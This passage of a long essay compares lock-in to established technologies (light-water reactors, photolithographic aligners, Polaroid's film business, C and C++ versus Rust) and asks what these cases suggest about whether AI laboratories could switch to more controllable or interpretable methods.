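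TerraPower has started building Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, but does not yet have a complete supply chain. In September 2026 it chose suppliers for 12 contracts as it continued to assemble one, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (2026). A light-water builder would find much of that chain already in place. Later that month the lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project. TerraPower says that construction will continue and that the plant will still enter service in 2031, as Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*.

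Neither plant has produced any electricity, so they are not enough to determine whether light water was the wrong choice. They do show that a different design can obtain a permit and a first site with public money and, at Seadrift, a customer whose needs match the design's strengths.

### The five questions

Nobody has shown that any rival to the light-water reactor was better overall. Heavy water's lead of ten percentage points in load factor is the firmest number, but it reflects the merits of both the reactor and the people running it. The extra time after a loss of coolant is a real benefit, but it helps in only one kind of accident.

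People learned slowly about reactors because each one took years to build and many more to judge. Britain waited about two decades for its second gas-cooled design to perform well. Turbines and ordinary civil engineering carried over from one reactor type to another, but fuel factories and regulators' knowledge carried over much less. An AI laboratory can train a small experimental model in days or weeks, so this history probably overstates the delay a new AI method would face, at least until somebody has to test it at full scale.

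Utilities in the 1960s bought reactors for the cheap electricity they promised, and gave safety little weight in choosing between designs. A safer reactor also protects the neighbours and, because one accident damages the whole industry, every other reactor owner. The utility that pays for the safer reactor cannot charge them for that protection.

Navy submarines gave light-water reactors the best setting for early development, because the navy could tolerate mistakes and did not need its reactors to compete with coal. Lindberg points out that gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors also had military patrons at first, because operators could refuel them while they ran, which suited the production of plutonium for weapons. That support weakened when military interest shifted to propulsion. Demand for industrial steam may now give gas-cooled reactors a similar chance to develop, though a chemical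 company is likely to be less patient than a navy.

Light-water reactors still dominate. The permit for a different type of reactor at Seadrift came more than forty years after Three Mile Island, and resulted from public support and a specialised demand for heat. Light-water designs are competing with such alternatives for new orders.

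## Polaroid and the makers of chip-printing machines

The power industry settled on light-water reactors before anyone had run many reactors of any kind. Two studies of manufacturers describe a different problem, in which a company sees a new design coming, spends heavily on it and still does badly. One is about makers of the machines that print circuits on silicon chips, and the other is about Polaroid, the American instant-camera company.

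### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit together

A manufacturer needs to know how to make each part of its product and how the parts affect one another. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, call the first component knowledge and the second architectural knowledge.

Henderson and Clark give the example of a company that makes large ceiling fans. Suppose a rival brings out a small portable fan with the same main parts. The motor and blade now sit together in the room, and the blade's performance interacts with the weight of the housing. The company still knows all about motors and blades, but part of what it knows about combining them no longer applies. Henderson and Clark call this kind of change an architectural innovation. Central air conditioning would be a bigger change, since it needs compressors and refrigerants that the company has never made, but nobody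 there could overlook it.

In a young industry, engineers try many arrangements. Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once one arrangement is widely accepted, engineers stop reconsidering it and compete by improving the parts. Their knowledge of how the parts fit together then shapes how the firm is organized and how they work. The fan company sets up a motor group and a blade group, which share a supervisor and meet every week. The control designers learn that they need to know the motor's power but not its materials, so they ignore news about materials. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at the fit between motor and housing, because that worked before. These habits save time and eventually become automatic.

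Problems arise when the connections change. In the 1970s, one carmaker used its normal methods to design a bonnet in a new, lighter steel, and in tests the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why".

An established firm therefore has to notice that the connections have changed, which its habits make harder, and then work out which habits to replace. A newcomer also has to learn the new arrangement, but it has no old habits to replace. In the earlier example of methods A and B, experience with A didn't help with B. Henderson and Clark describe a worse case, in which experience with the old arrangement hinders adapting to a new one.

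### Why the leading aligner makers kept losing their place

The machines in the study are called photolithographic aligners. An aligner holds a patterned mask over a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating and shines light through the mask. The light changes the coating where it lands, so the manufacturer can strip those areas away and work on the surface beneath. One chip can need as many as twenty rounds of this, and each layer has to line up precisely with the one before.

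Henderson and Clark spent two years studying the industry. They collected development costs and sales for every product-development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. To check each firm's history, they sent it to the people they had interviewed. The machine's basic principles hardly changed over those years, but the arrangement of its parts changed four times. The table shows each leader's share of all sales of its generation of machine up to 1986, adjusted for inflation.

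| Generation | Arrangement | Leader | How an earlier leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Mask touches wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection | Mirrors project the mask's image | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
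| Second stepper | Larger lenses; alignment at each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

No firm led two generations in a row, although the old leader had nearly always invested heavily in the next machine. The last row is provisional because second-generation steppers were still new in 1986.

Kasper Instruments started in 1968, and by 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners. In those five years its skilled designers cut the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to five. Pressing the mask against the wafer could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer, so in 1973 Kasper brought out the first contact aligner that could also work with a small gap between them.

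Every aligner had a mechanism for separating the mask from the wafer, and the gap made it far more important. In a contact aligner it only had to hold them apart while the operator lined them up, so its accuracy hardly mattered, but in a proximity aligner it had to keep the mask exactly parallel to the wafer and at exactly the right height while the light was on. Its ability to do this depended as much on how it fitted in with the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine addition to its product line and made slight changes to the old mechanism.

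When customers complained about the accuracy of the gap, Kasper blamed much of the trouble on wafer-processing errors, which it believed had caused most of the problems with its contact aligners. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards could work with a gap, but customers rarely used them that way. Then Canon introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism. A team at Kasper judged it by the standards they used for their own machines and called it "merely a copy". Kasper's sales declined until the company left the industry in 1981.

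Kasper had other troubles, as Henderson and Clark acknowledge, including an automatic alignment system that wasn't accurate enough and several changes of top management. But other firms made similar misjudgements. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how each part of the stepper would improve, but did not see that better lenses and coatings together would give it a decisive advantage. GCA at first dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy of its own. Even after GCA understood the threat, it struggled to respond because it had organised its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible for the connections between components that Nikon had changed.

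Kasper's inspection of the Canon machine is the episode most relevant to AI laboratories. A laboratory that assessed an unfamiliar kind of model with tests developed for large transformers might, in good faith, miss the model's advantages in the same way. A larger research budget would not correct the mistake, because the laboratory would see no reason to spend the money on the right problem.

### Polaroid's digital camera

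*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) is a case study of Polaroid's response to digital imaging. The company's engineers understood the technology well enough, but its senior managers did not want the business that came with it.

Polaroid had good reason to trust its methods. Its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to *Polaroid* (Davies, 2009), a set of MIT course slides that draws on the case study. The managers believed that long, expensive research produced great products, and that great products created their own demand. The SX-70 instant camera of 1972 had taken eight and a half years and $500 million to develop. The managers also believed that the profit in photography came from film, so Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost to keep people buying film. The profit margin on film was up to 70%, according to Enterprise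 Garage's summary of the study.

Polaroid moved early into digital work. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. By 1989 digital imaging took more than 40% of its research and development spending, and Davies puts the 1996 figure at 66%.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti later recounted that the digital group began work in the mid-1980s on a digital version of the classic Polaroid camera that would print its pictures on the spot. Neither the sensors nor the printers of the time were good enough, so the group turned to a digital camera without a printer. By 1993 it had a working prototype of a one-megapixel consumer camera, arguably the first of its kind.

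Managers who thought all the money was in film saw no sense in a camera without it. Routes2Market (2009) quotes an outside recruit who remembered them asking "Where's the film?" and described "a constant fight" with them. Polaroid sold the microelectronics laboratory in 1993 and did not announce the camera, the PDC-2000, until March 1996. By then, according to Enterprise Garage, Polaroid had about 40 rivals. The camera cost roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* dates the prototype to 1992 and attributes the delay to management and "several other reasons".

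The managers were much happier with Helios, a medical printer that used a laser to produce X-ray-quality pictures on film in about 90 seconds. A hospital that bought one for around $50,000 would have to keep buying film for it. In 1993 the brokers Prudential Securities forecast Helios sales of $50 million that year and $120 million the next, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*. Gavetti recalls that the senior managers moved the digital group to a digital X-ray machine, evidently Helios, and that it flopped. By Davies's figures, digital imaging had lost Polaroid $120 million to $130 million as of 1997, and established products still brought in more than 90% of its revenue. The company declared bankruptcy late in 2001.

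RCA, the American electronics company, had made a similar choice in the 1950s. According to Henderson and Clark, its research engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such a radio, using technology licensed from RCA, and RCA had great difficulty matching it.

So a research group can have a skill that its firm does not use. A safety team that builds models its company does not deploy may be in a similar position. But the Polaroid case is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests.

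The managers had reason to doubt digital cameras at the time. Fortune's *The New Look of Photography* (1991) predicted that electronic imaging would replace film during the 1990s, but film still produced far sharper pictures. Polaroid did eventually use its skill, and was a top seller of digital cameras by the late 1990s, according to Imperial College London, but this did not save the company. Its main business had also started shrinking before digital cameras were a threat. In 1988 a Merrill Lynch analyst told the Los Angeles Times (*Takeover Rumors Fly*) that yearly sales of instant cameras had fallen from about 7.3 million in the early 1980s to about 3.5 million. He blamed their price, competition from 35-millimetre cameras and the spread of one-hour photo shops.

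Polaroid also lacked some of the skills it needed. Routes2Market points out that it remained weak at making cheap electronics and developing products quickly, and that it never built a sales force or distribution for digital products. A company acquires these skills by selling digital cameras, which Polaroid's managers had put off doing. In this respect Polaroid does resemble the standard competency trap, where good results with the old method prevent practice with the new one. Polaroid needed practice in manufacturing and sales, which laboratory research could not have supplied.

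### Firms that made the change

Fujifilm, the Japanese film maker, depended on film as Polaroid did, but it survived. It sold digital cameras and also used its knowledge of chemistry and thin coatings to make materials for flat screens, cosmetics and medicines. Dependence on film profits therefore didn't guarantee failure. But Fujifilm is only a partial counterexample, because it survived largely by finding other things to sell, which a company can do without becoming good at the new technology.

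The aligner industry contains a clearer case. Canon and Nikon were new to aligners, but as camera makers they had decades of experience with lenses. *Exploring Capabilities in Rapidly Evolving Product Markets* (Thompson, 2005) cites substantial research finding that experience in an earlier industry strongly affects how well a firm does in a new one. A study by Mary Benner and Mary Tripsas, summarised in strategy+business' *The Shaping of New Product Features*, found that early makers of digital cameras also drew on their previous business when they chose features. Experience can evidently help or hinder a firm, depending on whether the old lessons still hold.

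A common recommendation is to put new work in a separate unit, so that the habits of the main business don't hold it back. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) examined 35 attempts at breakthrough products by 15 business units in nine industries. According to Management And Accounting Web, companies had organised these projects in four ways. Some ran them inside existing departments, some used teams drawn from several departments, and some used teams outside the hierarchy that had no support from it. Others created an "ambidextrous organisation", in which the new unit has its own staff, processes and culture but is tied to the parent company through senior management. O'Reilly and Tushman concluded that this last arrangement worked best.

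Thirty-five attempts divided among four arrangements leaves only a handful in some groups. The arrangements were not assigned at random, so companies that gave a project its own unit may have been the ones that already believed in it and would have funded it properly anyway. Hill notes in *Organizational Ambidexterity* that the article was also written for business readers. A later study of 13 organisations, which appears in EAPAD's *Charles A. O’Reilly*, found that separation alone was not enough and that success depended on a set of connected choices about the organisation's design and how its senior team worked.

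Polaroid had tried a good deal of separation. Its digital researchers had their own group, and in November 1989 it made medical imaging a full operating group, partly to sell Helios (Diagnostic Imaging, *Polaroid forms unit to sell imager*, 1990). The camera came out late and Helios flopped. O'Reilly and Tushman could fairly reply that the digital group lacked the support from senior managers that their design requires, but that reply makes their advice hard to test, because after a project fails one can nearly always find that senior managers didn't support it enough.

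### The problem of studying only failures

Researchers studied Polaroid because it had struggled, and Henderson and Clark chose chip-printing machines partly because several leading firms in that industry had lost their place. Kodak's failure has become a standard example in the same literature. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023), which revisits the usual account, observes that the literature tends to blame inertia. Polaroid and Kodak faced the same change at the same time, so they provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

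Studying only failed firms can mislead a researcher about why they failed. Suppose 100 leading firms face a new technology, and the managers of 80 of them cling to the old source of profit. Forty firms fail, including 32 of those 80. A researcher who studied only the failures would find that four out of five had stubborn managers, and might well conclude that stubbornness was the cause. But 48 of the 60 survivors, also four out of five, had stubborn managers too. Stubbornness has no effect on survival in this example, and nobody could discover that without looking at the survivors.

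Single cases can also be interpreted in very different ways. Gavetti faults Polaroid's managers for overruling the engineers. The management scholar Kamal Munir takes nearly the opposite view, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. He thinks the company should have restrained its inventiveness, and that some technical decisions are "too important to leave to engineers".

Henderson and Clark's study is less exposed to this problem than the Polaroid case, because it covers every development project in its industry, including the winners'. Clark had developed the idea in the car and ceramics industries, and the study tested it in a very different one. Its weakness is that the researchers already knew which firms had lost when they decided which changes counted as architectural, and they admit that the distinction is a matter of degree.

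Comparisons across firms would help most, but few exist. Cohen and Tripsas (2018), who followed photography firms through the change to digital, noted that surprisingly little research had examined why some established firms are better than others at inventing in a new field. *Cognition and Capabilities*, a study of the computer industry, found "little consensus" about what makes organisations innovative or inert. The cases give good reason to think that a capable firm can misjudge or neglect a new design, and they show in some detail how this happens. They don't show how often it happens, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that a given AI laboratory will do the same.

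### The five questions

The new designs were better in some respects and worse in others, at least at first. Customers who switched to proximity aligners got more usable wafers but slightly coarser patterns. Digital cameras took poorer pictures than film for years. Firms that judged either technology by their usual measure would have correctly found it inferior.

Learning was slow even for firms that owned the relevant technology. Kasper had eight years to improve its proximity aligner but failed. Xerox, which had invented the plain-paper copier, took almost eight years to answer the smaller and more reliable copiers that competitors introduced in the mid-1970s, and lost half its market share in that time. Both firms could reuse most of what they knew about the parts, but were delayed by what they had to learn about how the parts worked together.

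The largest difference between these cases and the worry about AI is that buyers wanted what the new designs offered. Chip makers paid for higher yields and the public bought digital cameras, so customers left Kasper and Polaroid for other firms, and both industries moved on even though individual firms were stuck. If buyers of AI do not pay extra for a model that is easier to understand or control, a newcomer that offers one cannot take customers from the leaders in this way.

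The successful newcomers had gained much of their practice in other markets, as Canon and Nikon had with cameras. Polaroid's digital researchers had generous funding from film and several years to experiment, but no market in which the company could learn to make and sell a product without film.

Competitors displaced the old designs by selling something better, but the change came too late to help Kasper and Polaroid. That remedy works only if newcomers can afford to compete. Aligner firms were fairly small, and an outsider with good optics could take the lead within a few years. A newcomer to frontier AI would need far more money before it could show that its method worked at full scale.

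## Memory-unsafe programming languages

Kasper and Polaroid lost customers to other firms that had adopted a new design. In systems software, which includes operating systems, browsers and the code inside devices, some of the largest incumbents are switching to new methods themselves. For decades they relied on C and C++, in which a common programming mistake can create a security vulnerability. Safer languages existed for most of that time, but Google's Android team began to favour them for new code only around 2019.

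### What a memory error is

A running program keeps its data in memory, which is a long row of numbered cells. A memory error happens when the program reads or writes cells that do not belong to the data it is supposed to be handling. C and C++ allow this because they leave the bookkeeping to the programmer. An array in C is little more than the address of its first cell, and the language does not check where it ends. This password check is adapted from an example in Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026):

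```c
char typed[8];            /* room for eight characters */
int  allowed = 0;         /* 0 means no, anything else means yes */

strcpy(typed, input);     /* copy whatever the user typed */
if (strcmp(typed, "heron42") == 0) allowed = 1;
if (allowed) open_account();
```

The command on the fourth line keeps copying until the input ends, even if it runs out of room. If somebody types twenty characters, the extra ones overwrite the neighbouring memory cells, where the program may keep `allowed`. `allowed` is then no longer zero, so the program opens the account despite a wrong password. Programs can also read past the end of the intended data, as in the Heartbleed bug of 2014, or keep using memory after releasing it, when it may already hold something else.

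Rust, a newer language, prevents most memory errors before the program runs. Every piece of memory has one owner, and other parts of the program may only borrow it under fixed rules. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, checks those rules and rejects code that could use memory after its release. When the size of a piece of memory is unknown until the program runs, the compiler adds a check that stops the program before it can read or write past the end. Programmers can suspend some of the rules inside blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware or calling old C code.

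### Why C and C++ lasted

Java and most other modern languages are memory-safe too, but they usually free unused memory while the program runs, which slows it down. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, no memory-safe language was as fast as C until a few years ago. In 2006, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began the work that became Rust, and the first stable version came out in 2015. A company that wrote an operating system in C in 2005 therefore had no better tool for the job.

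By the time Rust was ready, an enormous amount of software was already written in C. Wallach, who runs a programme on the problem at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Programmers had trained in C and C++, and their tools and shared libraries were built for those languages. The Intel researchers Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) acknowledge in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that Rust also takes somewhat longer to learn than C.

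Meanwhile, the industry became skilled at coping with memory errors. Google (2024) describes three generations of defence: patching flaws after discovery, making them harder to exploit, and searching for them automatically. One search method, fuzzing, feeds a program strange inputs until it fails. In a separate post, Google (2024) reported that its free fuzzing service had helped identify more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects. Wallach lists twelve such measures under the heading "We've tried everything!", but still attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors. The measures were probably all worthwhile, but each made it easier to keep using C.

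Buyers gave companies little reason to move away from memory-unsafe languages. Somebody choosing a phone cannot tell which language its image decoder is written in, and a hacking victim rarely learns which flaw let the attacker in. But Google had to spend engineers' time patching memory errors, and it says it changed its approach because managing them was becoming more expensive and complex.

### Safer languages for new code only

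Android's engineers moved new work to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone, apart from fixing bugs. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink merely because other kinds of flaw multiplied. Rust cannot explain the whole decline, because Android's own developers added very little of it before 2023. Java and Kotlin are also memory-safe, and Google thinks its efforts to harden the old C and C++ code may have helped.

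It seems odd that a system still consisting mostly of unsafe code should improve so fast. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, since people gradually find and fix the ones in code that stays put. If the average vulnerability survives for L years, the fraction remaining after t years is

remaining fraction = e^(−t/L)

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, the figure Google used in its simulation, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A broader study of open-source software implies an average lifetime of about four years, which would mean 3.4 times fewer.

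Suppose a firm introduces 100 memory errors a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average, so that it has about 250 at any time. If it stops introducing them, about 34 will be left after five years, even if it rewrites none of its old code. Google simulated a more realistic firm that took ten years to switch to memory-safe languages while its code doubled every six years. Vulnerabilities still fell sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code was growing.

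The formula describes an average, and some errors last much longer. *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs*, published by Curtail, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a memory error in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that had gone undetected for 16 years and through more than five million automated tests. Curtail has a commercial interest in rewriting, but the example still weakens the case for leaving old code alone. Attackers with similar models can now search code that was once too tedious to examine. Defenders can search it too, which would shorten the average lifetime if they find the errors before attackers do.

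### How much safer is Rust?

Vander Stoep reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ in Google's historical data, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust in Android. The Rust figure comes from a single error in about five million lines, and engineers caught that error before release.

The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, but even if the true rate were five times higher, the rate for C and C++ would still be a thousand times worse. A bigger problem is that the two figures may not measure the same thing. People have been looking for flaws in the C and C++ code for much longer, and Vander Stoep does not explain how Google calculated the historical rate. Engineers also chose which components to write in Rust, and may have chosen ones that were easier to get right. But even if testers have found only one in twenty of the errors in the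 Rust code, its rate would still be 250 times lower. The exact ratio is unreliable, but Rust's advantage is almost certainly large.

The same figures help answer a common objection, that Rust's "unsafe" blocks bring the old problem back. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. At the historical rate for C, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities rather than one.

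Rust had a second advantage, which matters more for the theory of competency traps. Google's engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. The comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, though the C++ work may have been harder. Most of the improvement in review time came between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects that the team had become better at Rust. A manager who had judged the language on the first year's review times would have underrated it.

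### Government guidance

Governments have mostly relied on persuasion. The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in *Software Memory Safety* (2023). In December 2023, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*. American officials then asked manufacturers with products written in unsafe languages to have a plan by 1 January 2026 for removing memory errors from their most important code, according to TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*. The NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued another joint guide in June 2025.

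The results look modest. CISA's August 2026 review found that 41.5% of the flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been among the most common nearly every year since 2019. Those types include memory errors and other familiar mistakes. Zorz (2026) observes in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that too many vendors have moved too slowly despite years of urging. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that two officials who had persuaded hundreds of companies to pledge safer products have since started their own organisation.

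Android changed its policy years before most of this guidance appeared, so the guidance can't have caused that change. The guidance may have helped engineers elsewhere persuade their managers, but that is hard to measure.

### Translating old code with AI

Google's approach avoided the work of rewriting code, but AI is now reducing that work. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write. Six teams started in June 2025, and in early 2026 Wallach thought it was too soon to say which was ahead.

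Arvinte and Cornelius are on the Intel team. Their tool has a language model translate C into Rust one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. After each translation, it connects the new Rust to the remaining C and runs any available tests on the combined program. On 80 small projects that DARPA's evaluators had chosen to be difficult, one model translated 70 well enough to pass every test, and another translated 75. Without the tests to guide them, the models translated 63 and 73, respectively.

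The team also translated a version of the Git command-line program, about 112,000 lines long, but withheld the tests. The translation cost about $2,500, or two cents a line, at about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces. The result compiled and contained no unsafe blocks, but several commands crashed immediately, and the model had left some file-handling functions empty. Eight hours of a developer's time and another $6.50 of AI use got it through the official benchmark script, and one command then gave exactly the right output. This is impressively cheap, but it is far from showing that the whole program could replace the original. The estimate of $1,000 a line presumably includes the testing that this experiment left out.

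Wallach thinks this evidence is harder to produce than the translation itself. Old programs often lack thorough tests, and when the code is the only record of what a program should do, it is unclear what counts as a faithful copy. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used AI to translate giflib, a small C image library, to Rust without losing speed, but found that the translation needed continued human oversight.

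Larger rewrites are also becoming practical. GitHub, the code-hosting company, moved the software that runs its Copilot assistant, more than 800,000 lines, to Rust in about 14.5 weeks while continuing to release new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The project shows how far the cost of switching has fallen, but it doesn't show a gain in safety, because the old code was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. AI agents might similarly reduce the cost of trying an unfamiliar method in AI research, where much of the expense is also engineering.

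### Where the change has stalled

Linux, Windows, Android and Git are keeping their C code and adding Rust around it, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). Firmware is especially difficult to move to Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius note that it cannot be written entirely in safe Rust because it accesses hardware directly, and that some simple devices cannot run Rust's standard library or have no Rust compiler.

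Rust's guarantee also depends on underlying unsafe code. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers used an AI scanner to find memory errors in Rust's standard library. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how some of these errors could affect programs with no unsafe code of their own. Safe Rust can therefore still go wrong, but engineers can at least concentrate their checking on a small part of the code.

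Rewriting code also introduces new bugs, whatever the language, as Google's argument about the age of code implies. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, replaced some of its basic commands with Rust versions, and these drew 44 security advisories. None concerned memory, but other kinds of bugs can also compromise a machine. Rewriting old code that rarely changes therefore removes the few memory errors that remain but adds other bugs.

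### What a trained model may lack

Android could change gradually because its components interact through defined interfaces. A Rust component can replace a C++ one or run alongside it as long as each can call the other, and Google spent money on making those calls safe and convenient. The team could ship its early Rust code in a few places and improve while the rest of the system kept working.

A large neural network has no comparable boundaries. Training adjusts all its numbers together, and the same numbers contribute to many tasks. Engineers cannot replace the part that writes legal advice with one that people can read, then run the old tests on the result. A laboratory that wanted a fundamentally different model would probably have to train a complete replacement, which customers would compare with the old model as a whole. The flaws also might not fade with age, because a model trained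 from scratch is equivalent to entirely new code.

The product around the model does have parts, however. Ordinary software sends requests to the main model, and smaller models may screen them or check the answers. An inherently interpretable model, designed so that people can understand how it works, could start in one of those jobs even if it were too expensive to replace the main model. Its makers would gain practice and some income. This would only begin the change, because the main model would remain as hard to understand as before.

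### The five questions

Rust has a very large advantage in memory safety. Unlike the advantages claimed for rival reactors, memory safety can be defined exactly, and a compiler can reject a program that breaks the language's rules. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system is pursuing the aims its developers intended, so a laboratory would find it much harder to recognise a safer method.

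Android's programmers needed several years to become fully comfortable with Rust, but they could use most of what they knew about operating systems, and many worked in both Rust and C++. By 2025 they were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

Buyers hardly rewarded memory safety, but the lack of it harmed Google, which later found that the safer language also saved its developers time. For AI, this is the most encouraging part of the case. A laboratory might adopt a more controllable method without customer demand if failures of control harmed it enough, or if the method made its own work easier. Harm that fell entirely on other people would not give the laboratory the same incentive to change.

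Programmers gained early experience with Rust at Mozilla and then in new Android components, such as the one that stores cryptographic keys. By the end of 2022, Android contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust, according to Google (2022). Rust didn't need a separate division or specialised market, because programmers could add it to a product already built with memory-unsafe languages.

The lock-in to C and C++ has weakened but not ended. It weakened mainly because a technical advance removed the speed penalty of memory safety, and developers could adopt that advance one component at a time. Of the three ways out that Lindberg considered for reactors, regulation and a niche market contributed little, and the crisis was harm that built up slowly rather than a single disaster.

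## How AI laboratories have changed methods before

Android's engineers could change languages one component at a time, but AI groups have several times replaced the central part of a working product, usually within a few years. These replacements are the best evidence against the claim that laboratories are in a competency trap, because the groups gave up mature methods that their engineers were very good at using.

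### Speech recognition

For decades most speech recognisers had the same design. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a sequence of states, each corresponding to part of a sound. A Gaussian mixture model, a formula made of overlapping bell curves, estimated how well each short slice of the recording fitted each state. A search program called a decoder then combined these estimates with a language model to find the most likely words.

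Around 1990, researchers had tried replacing the mixtures of bell curves with neural networks that had a single hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output). The improvement was too small for the networks to displace the mixtures, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. For years afterwards, the networks were used mainly to supply extra inputs to the established system.

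In 2009 networks with many layers began to do well on TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences small enough for researchers to try many variants. In larger tests that followed, these networks reduced the share of words transcribed incorrectly from 27.4% to 18.5% on recorded telephone conversations, from 16.0% to 12.3% on Google's voice input, and from 18.8% to 17.5% on broadcast news. On the telephone conversations, a network trained on 309 hours of speech matched an older type of system trained on 2,000 hours.

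The telephone experiment also shows how researchers could have dismissed neural networks on good evidence. The simplest network, with one hidden layer, had an error rate of 29.4%, compared with 27.4% for the mixtures, so anyone who had tested only that version would have correctly reported that it was worse. The error rate fell to 25.7% when the network also took in neighbouring slices of sound, to 19.6% with seven layers, and lower still after further adjustments.

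The usual way of preparing the sound also put the networks at a disadvantage. Engineers had learned to convert recordings into roughly independent numbers because the mixtures worked best with those. Deep networks did not need this, and on TIMIT their error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with less-processed sound. Kasper's engineers made a similar mistake when they judged Canon's aligner by the standards of their own machines.

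But experience with the old method was much more of a help than a hindrance in adopting the new one. The speech groups kept the hidden Markov models, the language model and the decoder. They also used the old recogniser to label the training data, by matching each slice of sound to a state in the hidden Markov models. Hinton and colleagues report that more accurate old systems produced labels that trained more accurate networks, so a group with an excellent traditional recogniser started with an advantage.

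### Google Translate

Google Translate relied on phrase tables for its first ten years, as Le and Schuster (2016) recall in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. The program looked up pieces of a sentence in a list of word sequences and their possible translations, then assembled the most likely combination. A neural system instead learns from sentences paired with their translations and produces the whole translation itself.

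Neural translation attracted wide interest in 2014, but at first it was often less accurate than systems based on phrase tables, especially with very large collections of training text. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, attribute this to neural systems being slow to train and run, handling rare words badly, and sometimes leaving part of a sentence untranslated. Because training was slow, researchers could also run fewer experiments, so they gained experience with neural translation more slowly than with phrase tables.

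Google's engineers solved the rare-word problem by splitting words into fragments, a technique the company had used in speech recognition for Japanese and Korean. They made the system faster by using less precise arithmetic and Google's new chips. People who compared the translations found 60% fewer errors on average in the new system's output than in translations made with phrase tables. The test used isolated, simple sentences, so the improvement on difficult documents may have been smaller.

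In September 2016, Google switched all of its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to a neural system, according to Google Research. This was about two years after the first strong results from neural translation. Google had spent a decade refining the phrase tables in its older system, but that work did not delay the switch for long once the neural system was clearly better.

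### The transformer, and a second look at images

Google's translation network was itself out of date within a year. It was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence in order, so each step has to wait for the one before. In 2017, other Google researchers introduced the transformer, which uses attention to let every word draw directly on every other. This allows chips to process a whole passage at once during training. On a standard English-to-French test, the transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.95 for the recurrent network.

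By 2022 transformers had spread well beyond language. They held the top five places on the largest image-classification benchmark and led in object detection and speech recognition, as Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) describe in *Should attention be all we need?* In image recognition they displaced convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture and had dominated the field for most of the previous decade.

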